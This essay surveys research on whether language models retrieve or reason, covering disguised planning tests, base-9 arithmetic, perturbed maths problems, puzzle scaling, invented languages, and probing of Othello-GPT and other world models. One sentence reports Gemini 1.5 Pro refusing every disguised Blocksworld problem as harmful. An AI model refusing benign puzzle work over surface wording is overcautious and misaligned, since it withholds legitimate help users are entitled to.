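If the retrieval claim is true, the score should fall to what a solver with no matching examples would get. That is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and practically zero when the answer is a ten-step plan, because a guessed plan is almost never correct. If the model has learned a general method and the new wording doesn't make the problems harder for it, the score should stay the same.

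Most real results fall somewhere between these predictions, and they are hard to interpret because people also do worse on unfamiliar versions. A well-known example is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Griggs and Cox (1982) gave students the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and nearly three quarters chose the right cards. Hardly anyone did when the rule was about letters and numbers. Griggs and Cox thought that the beer rule reminded the students of real experiences, so by this test the students look rather like retrievers too. (Other psychologists think that catching rule-breakers is simply a different task from checking whether a rule is true.)

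Scores on long answers are also harder to interpret, because independent errors accumulate over the steps of a plan. A model that gets each step right 99.8% of the time would complete about 98% of ten-step plans, but at 94% per step it would complete only 54%. A small drop in accuracy per step can therefore almost halve the score, even if the model uses the same method. A fall to nearly zero is much harder to explain this way, and a score that hardly changes is hard to explain by retrieval.

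The test also depends on what makes two problems similar. If it is their wording, changing the vocabulary removes the match. If it is their structure alone, as a critic could argue, a model would have to work out the structure from the rules before it could retrieve anything, and that is a large part of solving the problem.

### Blocksworld in disguise

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued that language models plan by "approximate retrieval", writing something that resembles the plans in their training text without working out whether each step is possible. His group built *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning problems, and has used it to test new models ever since.

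Many of these problems take place in Blocksworld, a toy world where a hand rearranges lettered blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes the four possible actions: picking up a block, putting it down, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. The hand can hold only one block at a time, and it can't take a block that has another on top. The prompt states all these rules, so a solver needs no other knowledge.

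Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but renames the actions and conditions. Picking up becomes "attack", putting down becomes "succumb", stacking becomes "overcome" and unstacking becomes "feast". "Province" means that nothing is on top of an object, "planet" that it is on the table, "harmony" that the hand is empty, and "pain" that the hand is holding the object. The prompt doesn't explain these meanings. It states only that attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony, and that afterwards pain is true and the other three are false. Suppose that A and B are on the table and the goal is to have A on B. The solution is to pick up A and stack it on B, which in Mystery Blocksworld becomes attacking A and overcoming A from B. The renaming removes only what *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) calls "lexical cues".

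In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave a range of models both versions of 600 problems. Each problem had three to five blocks and needed a plan of 2 to 16 steps. The table shows results for prompts without a solved example.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% |
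| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

Leaving o1-preview aside for now, this is the collapse that the retrieval claim predicts. A solved example in the prompt helped a little, but the best score on the disguised problems was still only 4.3%, by GPT-4. Extra slips caused by the awkward vocabulary are not a good explanation, because on ten-step plans they would have had to lower GPT-4's accuracy per step from about 90% to about 53%, which is more than one would expect.

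The vocabulary may also have interfered with the test, though, because "attack" and "pain" have strong associations of their own. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer any of the disguised problems, on the grounds that a reply would be harmful. These figures also include no human score for comparison. In an earlier study by the same group, 39 of 50 people found a valid plan for a plain Blocksworld problem, so even the plain version isn't trivial, and some of those people would surely have struggled with the disguised version's provinces and harmony.

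Valmeekam and colleagues also ran an experiment that is harder to explain away, in which the prompt included a dictionary for translating the disguised words back into plain ones. Language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, so GPT-4 could in principle have translated each problem, solved it as it solved the plain ones and translated the answer back. That should have brought its score close to 35%, but it reached only 10%. GPT-4 apparently had both abilities it needed but usually failed to apply one to the result of the other.

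### o1-preview and a revised account

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It solved 53% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, far more than any earlier model. By then the disguised wording had been public for two years, so Valmeekam and colleagues also made a fresh version that replaced the words with random strings. Earlier models had solved none of these problems, and o1-preview solved 37%. It also took longer when the words were less familiar, averaging 40 seconds on plain problems, 83 on Mystery Blocksworld and 111 on the random strings.

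The group's follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern in Logistics, a set of problems about delivering packages by truck and plane. The model o1-preview solved 94% of the plain problems and 52% of the disguised ones.

These results don't fit either prediction very well. A strict retriever should have scored almost nothing on random strings, while a solver that worked only from the stated rules should have scored equally well on random strings and plain blocks. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in every version, in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview also solved only 24% of 110 undisguised problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers gave 100 plain problems an impossible goal, it recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote complete but necessarily wrong plans for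 54.

Kambhampati's group changed its account in response. In the two 2024 papers, the group described earlier language models as approximate retrievers, but wrote that o1 "seems to have been trained to be an approximate reasoner". They guessed that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to choose useful reasoning steps, and classed it as a new kind of system, a "Large Reasoning Model".

The revised account predicts that models without this kind of training will keep failing disguised problems, however large they are. The revision could be seen as renaming a counterexample to dismiss it, but in Lakatos's terms it is progressive if predictions like this come true.

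### Disguised planning with newer models

The results of one later study fit the prediction well, and those of another fit it less well. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on eight kinds of planning problem from an international competition for planning software. They generated 45 new problems of each kind, many of them far larger than PlanBench's. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. In the disguised versions, they replaced the name of every action, property and object with a random string. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

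| Solver | Plain, out of 360 | Disguised, out of 360 | Disguised as a share of plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 | 100% |

GPT-4.1, the only model in the table that isn't a reasoning model, failed every disguised problem, as the revised account predicts. The reasoning models all kept more than half of their plain score. Current models still show the drop, but it is down to about 6% in the best one here, and it is hard to see how a model that needs familiar wording could solve 231 problems made of random strings.

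These models have read a great deal about such puzzles and might recognise them by their structure. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning for this and found that it regularly identified four of the eight disguised puzzles, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but never the other four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 141 to 134 on the puzzles it never identified and from 104 to 97 on the ones it did. If its success depended on recognition, it should have lost much more on the puzzles it never identified.

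This doesn't rule out a subtler kind of dependence on the training text. In Blocksworld the model often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch. Its training text must contain that strategy many times. But applying a known general strategy to new cases is compatible with the known-ideas claim and contradicts the retrieval claim.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning when the problems were disguised. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some problems because it ran out of tokens. People also do extra work when a familiar problem is put in unfamiliar terms.

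In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) report the less favourable result for Kambhampati's revised account. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model that predates Alibaba's reasoning models, on 40 Blocksworld problems, and replaced the names with meaningless ones in stages.

| Share of names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
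| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The 40 problems were the same every time, so only the names can explain the difference between 27 solved problems and 16. But 16 is far more than the retrieval account predicted for a model of this kind, which was close to zero. The model probably did better than predicted because the problems were easy. They came from a set in which the median problem needs only four steps, and in about one problem in eight the goal already holds at the start. Perhaps a model without reasoning training can follow unfamiliar rules for a few steps and then loses track. Forty problems are too few to support a more exact explanation.

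### Arithmetic in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of familiar problems rather than just the wording, so a model that retrieved the familiar answer would be wrong. They took eleven tasks that models did well and altered an assumption behind each. For instance, they asked about chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero, and chords on a guitar with unusual tuning.

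Wu and colleagues' best-known task is addition in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. In 48 + 25, the 8 and 5 make thirteen, which is one nine and four left over. The answer ends in 4 and the 1 carries over, giving 74, where ordinary addition gives 73. A model that ignored the instruction to use base 9 would still get about a quarter of random two-digit sums right, because those sums involve no carrying. The test therefore used only sums whose answers differ between the two bases.

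GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10 and much less accurate in base 9. It could usually count in base 9, so it had not simply misunderstood the instruction. On the other tasks, too, scores were clearly better than chance but clearly worse than on the familiar version. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some abstract skill but often relied on narrow procedures that don't transfer.

The most telling result is that GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Base 9 is mathematically no harder than base 8, but programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so the training text contains far more about them. A person might also find base 9 slow, but someone who understood how number bases work and had plenty of time shouldn't find it harder than base 8. This is good evidence that the model's skill depended on how often a task appeared in its training text. It doesn't support the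 strict retrieval claim, which can't explain why GPT-4 did better than chance in base 9.

Reasoning models reduced this dependence without removing it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1 on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. It did far better than earlier models on many of them, but it still made more mistakes and wrote more reasoning when the task or the correct answer was improbable. Both studies are too old to show how well current models add in base 9, although the small drop on disguised planning gives some reason to expect them to do much better than GPT-4.

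### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Apple, tested language models on school mathematics. Developers had long measured their models on GSM8K, a public set of word problems for children, and high scores might have come from contamination. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the test.

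Most models scored lower on average than on the original problems, and their scores varied from version to version. GPT-4o lost less than half a percentage point, and only some of the smaller models lost a lot. Drops of this size don't prove that the models had memorised GSM8K, though many readers took them as proof. A model that could answer only by recalling stored matches should have failed on nearly all the new versions, since the new numbers changed the answers.

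The variation is even weaker evidence. A model that solves each problem with probability 0.8 will have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points on a test of 100 problems, because √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. Over 50 such tests, the gap between its best and worst scores would be around 18 points by chance alone. For one of the models with an average near 80%, Gemma 2 9B, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a gap of about 12 points. (Chance produces a somewhat smaller gap when some problems are much easier than others, but 12 points still needs no special explanation.)

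In a second experiment, which had a much larger effect, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Scores on such problems fell by about 66 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, 32 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview.

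This looks like a habit from the training text, where a number in a word problem nearly always matters. Children learn the same habit from the same kind of problem. Around 1980, French researchers asked 97 primary school pupils how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and 76 of them worked out an age from the numbers of animals. The drop therefore shows that models, like people, can apply a routine without checking whether it fits. It doesn't show that the models had no general method for the original problems.

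The drop from changed names and numbers had almost vanished in the strongest ordinary model of 2024, but irrelevant clauses still lowered o1-preview's score substantially. Developers have replaced o1-preview several times since, so we can't infer from its score how well current models ignore irrelevant details.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 an overlapping group at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They made puzzles larger while keeping the rules the same, rather than changing surface details. A model that has learned the rules should still solve puzzles with more pieces, while one that depends on worked examples should fail at sizes its training text doesn't cover.

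One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. In another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be with someone else's partner unless their own partner is there too.

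The reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on medium-sized puzzles but failed on larger ones. They solved almost none of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with ten or more disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had space left. Including the complete method in the prompt did not improve their results on the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around a hundred correct moves in that puzzle, but it went wrong after about four moves in a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only eleven. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that river crossings with more than two pairs may be rare on the web, an explanation that assumes the models retrieve solutions from their training text.

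Critics replied within days. The most widely shared response was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author. (He later said he had written it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.) Its two serious objections were that some of the Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models to write out and that some of the river crossings had no solution. The original paper used a boat for three people in its larger crossings, but under these rules that boat can't take six or more pairs across, so the models got no credit on those puzzles whatever they wrote.

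Both objections are correct, but they explain only some of the failures. If each move takes ten tokens, a solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models had. A solution for ten disks needs only about 10,000, but the models failed there too. They also failed on small river crossings that do have solutions.

Accumulated mistakes may explain more. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. On a chart, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the model is equally accurate on each move throughout. Accumulated mistakes would also explain why including the method in the prompt didn't help, since a model that knows the method can still make mistakes when following it. They don't explain why the models began to write less.

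In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments, with mixed results. When the researchers used only solvable river crossings, models easily solved some with more than 100 pairs. Crossings that large require a boat that holds at least four people, which allows a simple routine that a model can repeat. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they were allowed to solve the puzzle in stages.

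Newer results show that long solutions are not a general barrier. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They gave each call to a small OpenAI model just one move to make, included the strategy in the prompt and let several calls vote on each move, so no single run of a model produced the whole solution. But in the planning study by Corrêa and colleagues, single models wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729. Their scores still fall as problems get larger. The same happens to conventional planning programs with a time limit, which don't retrieve plans from the web, so the decline alone is not evidence that the models do.

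### Rules for invented languages

All these tests start from something familiar. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* describes a test meant to avoid this by using made-up languages whose rules break the usual patterns of English. The prompts describe each rule in words, without examples of correct output. The researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one of the strings, in unrelated contexts.

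The prompts in the first of three groups of tasks listed pairs of letters that are very rare in English. In one version, the pairs were the building blocks of a new language, and the model had to write a story in it. In another, the model was given the same list but had to write an ordinary English story. If models only echoed unusual material from the prompt, both stories should contain a similar share of rare pairs. The median share in GPT-4o's stories was 57% for the new language and 0.2% for ordinary English.

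In the second group, models had to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When a second version of the prompt required the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar verbs. In the third group, models had to translate between invented languages with around fifteen rules at once, covering tense, possession, word order and family relations. The correct answer in the harder translation task consisted mainly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt, so copying from the prompt could not help.

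The researchers ran GPT-4o, OLMo, the base model of Llama 3 70B, and Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning mode. On the harder translation, Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, and it was sometimes exactly right. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. An exact match under that many unfamiliar rules is strong evidence against the word-statistics claim, because counts of short sequences could not plausibly produce it.

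The case is much weaker for base models, although the preprint extends its conclusion to them. Llama, the only base model in the experiment, used rare letter pairs slightly more often when they formed the language than when they were only mentioned, but the difference could easily be due to chance. It beat random strings on the easier translation, but a model could do that by repeating pieces of the prompt. When the harder task made this impossible, Llama's score fell to zero. A critic who applies the parrot claim only to base models could cite these results as support.

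The experiment has other limits. The researchers counted any movement in the right direction as success, because they wanted to show that models can follow rules, not that they do so reliably. They acknowledge that output alone can't show whether a failing model missed the rule or couldn't carry it out. They also found that a copying error had reduced the variety of the prompts in one of the story tasks. The models are well behind the leading ones of 2026, and the preprint's finding that unfamiliar symbols made every model worse may apply less strongly to those. The prompts also state every rule, so they don't test the separate ability to work out an unstated rule from a few examples, as François Chollet's ARC puzzles do.

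### Extrapolating from what is already there

In many of these results, models do better than retrieval alone would allow but depend too much on familiar material to be using a fully general method. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) propose a position in between in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, first circulated in 2025. They argue that a model extrapolates from "priors", the regularities it learned from its training text, and that the prompt determines which priors it uses. They call this context-directed extrapolation.

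One of their examples is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which the base model of Llama 3 70B completes with 12. The rule is to add the numbers and then add one. They argue that the model has learned to add from its training text, and that the two solved sums direct it to a modified form of addition. Base models need examples to direct them in this way, but models trained to follow instructions can use a description of the task instead.

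Bonial and colleagues describe how far this ability goes using terms from a scheme that teachers use to classify learning. They think that models can remember and, in a limited sense, understand, but cannot apply knowledge to a new kind of problem where nobody has pointed out the relevant generalisation. They cite a test that involves spotting a social blunder in a short story. Children aged 9 to 11 scored 0.82 on average and the best models scored 0.4, but these were models from 2023. They also cite the tasks of Wu and colleagues as proof that models can't transfer what they know, although Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had abstract skills to some extent.

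It is less clear what the view rules out. Bonial and colleagues make two predictions and name one result that would count against them. The first prediction is that rewording a prompt without changing the task will affect results more than removing the cue that selects the right prior. This is odd, because if the cue does what the theory says, removing it should matter most. The second is that scores on new kinds of problem will vary a lot from one wording to another when the relevant priors are weak. This could be shown to be false, but only if someone measures the strength of the priors separately instead of inferring it from the failures.

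Context-directed extrapolation would be in doubt if a model kept up its performance on new kinds of problem when the prompt ruled out the use of training priors. Even then, its proponents would call their account "incomplete", not false. Disguised planning comes close to this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 5% fewer problems on the four puzzles it never recognised when random strings replaced every word that might have pointed to a prior. A defender could answer that the training text also contains general methods for planning, which are priors too. That may well be right, but if a prior can be a method as general as planning or addition, context-directed extrapolation becomes hard to tell apart from the known-ideas claim, and nothing in this section counts against it.

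Bonial and colleagues also concede that for base models their view can't be distinguished from stochastic parroting, since both describe a model that continues a sequence using patterns from its training. They see the difference in instruction-following models, which solve logic problems without examples. A supporter of the parrot view could accept that result and attribute it to post-training.

The view would rule out more if it predicted how a score depends on the training text. A study by Niu and colleagues (2025) shows how this could work. When a random token A is followed by B in a prompt, many models can predict B when A appears again. The study found that this ability worked less well with tokens that were rare in the training text. A general copying rule should work equally well for any token, so this result favours extrapolation from priors. If a later model did equally well with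 rare and common tokens, that would be evidence against the view. For a model with public training data, such as Pythia, anyone can count the tokens and state the expected difference before running the test.

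## Looking inside a model that learned Othello from move lists

Two people can give the same correct directions through a city, one from hundreds of memorised routes and the other from a mental map. You can tell them apart only when somebody closes a road or asks for a route that the first person never learned. The tests described so far all look for cases of this kind. Some researchers doubt that output can ever settle the question, because a critic can always suppose a larger collection of stored patterns that would produce it, as Block did with his conversation machine. They think we have to look at how the model produces its output.

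It is hard to check what a language model represents internally, because nobody can list everything it ought to represent when it writes about a divorce, for example. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) therefore used Othello, where the state of the board is always known. They wanted to find out whether a network that predicts sequences relies on "surface statistics" or on an internal representation of the process that produces the sequences.

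### Sixty squares and no board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the legal moves from a list of moves requires tracking the whole game.

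Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), it has about 25 million parameters, which is very few by current standards. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied at the start. The lists don't include colours, and nothing in them indicates that the squares form a grid. The training data contained no English, so the results apply to language models only by analogy.

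One version of the model learned from about 112,000 games played mostly by strong human players, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the first version's preferred move was illegal 5.17% of the time and the second's 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

The second version can't have done this by memorising games. There are about 24.6 million legal ways to play the first ten moves, more than the number of games it learned from. Li and colleagues also trained a version without games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was only 0.02%. But the model might instead have learned many rules of thumb about which squares tend to be playable after which others.

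### Reading the board and then changing it

The researchers used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a given fact from a model's internal activity. After each move, every layer of Othello-GPT produces a list of 512 numbers. The probe used these numbers to classify each square as black, white or empty. The researchers trained it on some positions, labeled with the correct boards, and tested it on others.

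The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for a probe of the same type on an untrained network and 47% for guessing "empty" every time. The comparison with the untrained network matters because the probe itself learns. The move list determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from any record of the moves, even if the network had learned nothing.

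Even a perfect probe shows only that the model contains information about the board. This internal board might be a by-product that has no effect on the model's predictions, just as an odometer records how far a car has travelled but doesn't affect its motion.

Li and colleagues tested this by changing the internal board. They chose one disc in a position and adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe classified that disc as the other colour. They repeated the adjustment in five successive layers, because later layers would otherwise draw on unedited information and undo the change. Then they let the model finish its calculation. If the model used the internal board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the edited board, even though the move list had not changed.

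After the edit, the model's predicted moves closely matched the legal moves on the edited board. The researchers counted the legal moves the model missed and the illegal ones it included. Across 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the edited board, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

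This result matters much more than the probe's accuracy. No training game contained those impossible boards, so the model can't have retrieved its answers from the training games. Counts of move sequences can't explain the result either, because the sequence stayed the same and only the model's internal board changed.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues had also tried a simpler, linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the model's internal numbers. It was wrong for at least 20% of squares, so they concluded that the model stored the board in a more complicated form.

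Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model records whether each disc belongs to the player who is about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. With this encoding, the same rule for legal moves works on every turn. The earlier linear probe was trained to read colour, which it couldn't compute from this encoding because a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and a weighted sum can't express that combination. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty", the best were right for 99.6% of squares. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports a linear encoding, even in a version of Othello-GPT with a single layer.

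This makes it much less likely that the probe is working out the board itself, since a weighted sum can't replay a game of Othello. It also makes editing simpler. To turn one of "your" discs into one of "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the model's activity, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* takes these edits to demonstrate that the represented board causally determines the model's output.

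Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often has the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board. It can't have worked those moves out from the finished board, so the usual account, in which the model first updates its internal board and then uses it to pick out the legal moves, is incomplete. They suggest that a simpler method may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the internal board still changed the predictions in late positions, so the model probably uses more than one method at once.

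### A taxi driver's map of Manhattan

Predicting legal moves can be a very weak test of whether a model knows the state of a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

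Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some variation for traffic, and a third from random walks. The first model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, and a probe could usually identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's activity.

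Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any directions that work after one must also work after the other. The shortest-route model scored 10% on this test and the random-walk model 50%. They also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they instead used correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one.

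Detours also led to invalid routes. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The random-walk model was much less affected and still produced valid routes about half the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

The 97% comes from the shortest-route model, but the map printed in the paper comes from the random-walk model. People often mistakenly combine the two results and describe a single model that gives good routes from an incoherent map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of both models in *World Modeling in Transformers*, a September preprint, and reached different conclusions about each.

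They found a very good map in the random-walk model. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections, and could usually also tell which intersection each street leads to. They then edited the position, as Li and colleagues had edited the Othello board. In 200 test cases, they moved the taxi's internal position to another intersection one turn from the destination. The model chose the correct turn from the new position 93% of the time. It chose that turn 8% of the time when they used a random intersection instead, and never when they made no edit.

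If the map is good, the bad routes need another explanation. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model's representation of its current position becomes unreliable. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, so their representations overlap. On long rides far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens, and the model may pick a turn that is legal only at some other intersection. When the researchers repeatedly strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score on the test of Vafa and colleagues rose from 52% to 69%, so the weakened signal explains some of the failures but perhaps not all.

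The shortest-route model does have a poor map. Beckmann and colleagues could read its position with 90% accuracy at only 13% of intersections. It does contain usable information about the direction of its destination, which presumably helps it find good routes on a grid of streets. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for this model, which produces the more impressive routes.

They also applied their tests to Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well, which supports Li and colleagues, but the version trained on human games did badly. The second result may be more relevant to language models, which also learn from what people produce, though that version had less than 1% as many games to learn from. The tests can also be applied directly to language models. GPT-4 solved all of a set of puzzles about seating three people. But when two different sets of clues left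 the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were consistent with each set, and it scored only 21% on this test.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that can predict planets' positions has also learned Newton's law.

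They trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. Their idea was that a model which already represents masses and distances should need only a few examples, since the force is a simple function of them:

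F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to find the formula that best fitted them, and it returned a different, absurd formula for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force didn't depend on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

The absurd formulas are less informative than they look, because a program that has to fit a formula to bad predictions will produce nonsense. The poor predictions are good evidence that the model's internal representation wasn't organised around forces, but Kepler showed that orbits can be predicted without them.

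Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the model had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together, and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so the model would learn to recover from its own small errors.

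What this kind of network learned then depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse (Kepler's description of an orbit) almost perfectly, and the force (Newton's) less well. With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

This doesn't mean that the model discovered gravity. Liu and colleagues limited it to two positions because they knew that Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two, and a model with so little information has few other ways to predict it. The model given more of the orbit also predicted it better, so ordinary training would favour the ellipse. The researchers also used only probes, and didn't edit the represented force to see whether the predicted orbit changed.

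### Hawks, doves and inflation

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that researchers read far too much into probes. They were responding to a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Llama 2. Many people took this as proof that the model had a map of the world and was not a stochastic parrot.

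Altmeyer and colleagues fed a small, untrained network noisy coordinates of places along with hundreds of random numbers, and a linear probe could recover a rough world map from the network. The comparison with Llama 2 isn't quite fair, because their network received the coordinates as input while Llama 2 received only names. Still, it shows that a probe can find a map in a system that has learned nothing.

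Their second experiment used a language model trained to classify sentences from the US Federal Reserve as "hawkish" (favouring higher interest rates) or "dovish" (favouring lower ones). They trained a probe to estimate inflation from the model's activity. They then ran what we might call a parrot test, reasoning that if the model understands inflation, the probe should respond to sentences about prices and ignore sentences about birds.

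The probe gave high estimates of inflation for sentences about rising prices and low ones for sentences about falling prices. But it also gave high estimates for sentences about growing numbers of hawks, such as "The number of hawks is at all-time highs," and low ones for sentences about dwindling numbers of doves. The effect was only somewhat weaker for birds. Altmeyer and colleagues, who used ten sentences of each kind, conclude that the probe's success is very much in line with the parrot metaphor.

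The test is a good idea, but this version was biased against the model. "Hawk" and "dove" are close to words the model had learned to associate with monetary policy, and the bird sentences imitate the Federal Reserve's style. The researchers also picked half of the sentences by hand after sorting candidates by the probe's estimates, which could have exaggerated the effect. The probe had trained only on central-bank text, so nothing in its training required it to distinguish prices from birds. It may have responded to a general idea of things going up while the model represented the difference well. A better test would fix the sentences in advance, avoid hawks and doves, and include irrelevant sentences in the probe's training.

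Othello-GPT has passed a similar test. Li and colleagues edited each disc in turn and measured how much the model's preferred move depended on it. In the version trained on random games, the discs that made the move legal had a large effect, and the other discs nearly always had a smaller one.

### Tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku

Othello-GPT and the models of taxi routes and orbits do not write text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that does, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model, produced individual answers. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Its units, called features, often correspond to a recognisable concept such as "Texas" or "words that rhyme with *habit*". They used this network to find which features influence which others, and checked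 the results by editing the original model.

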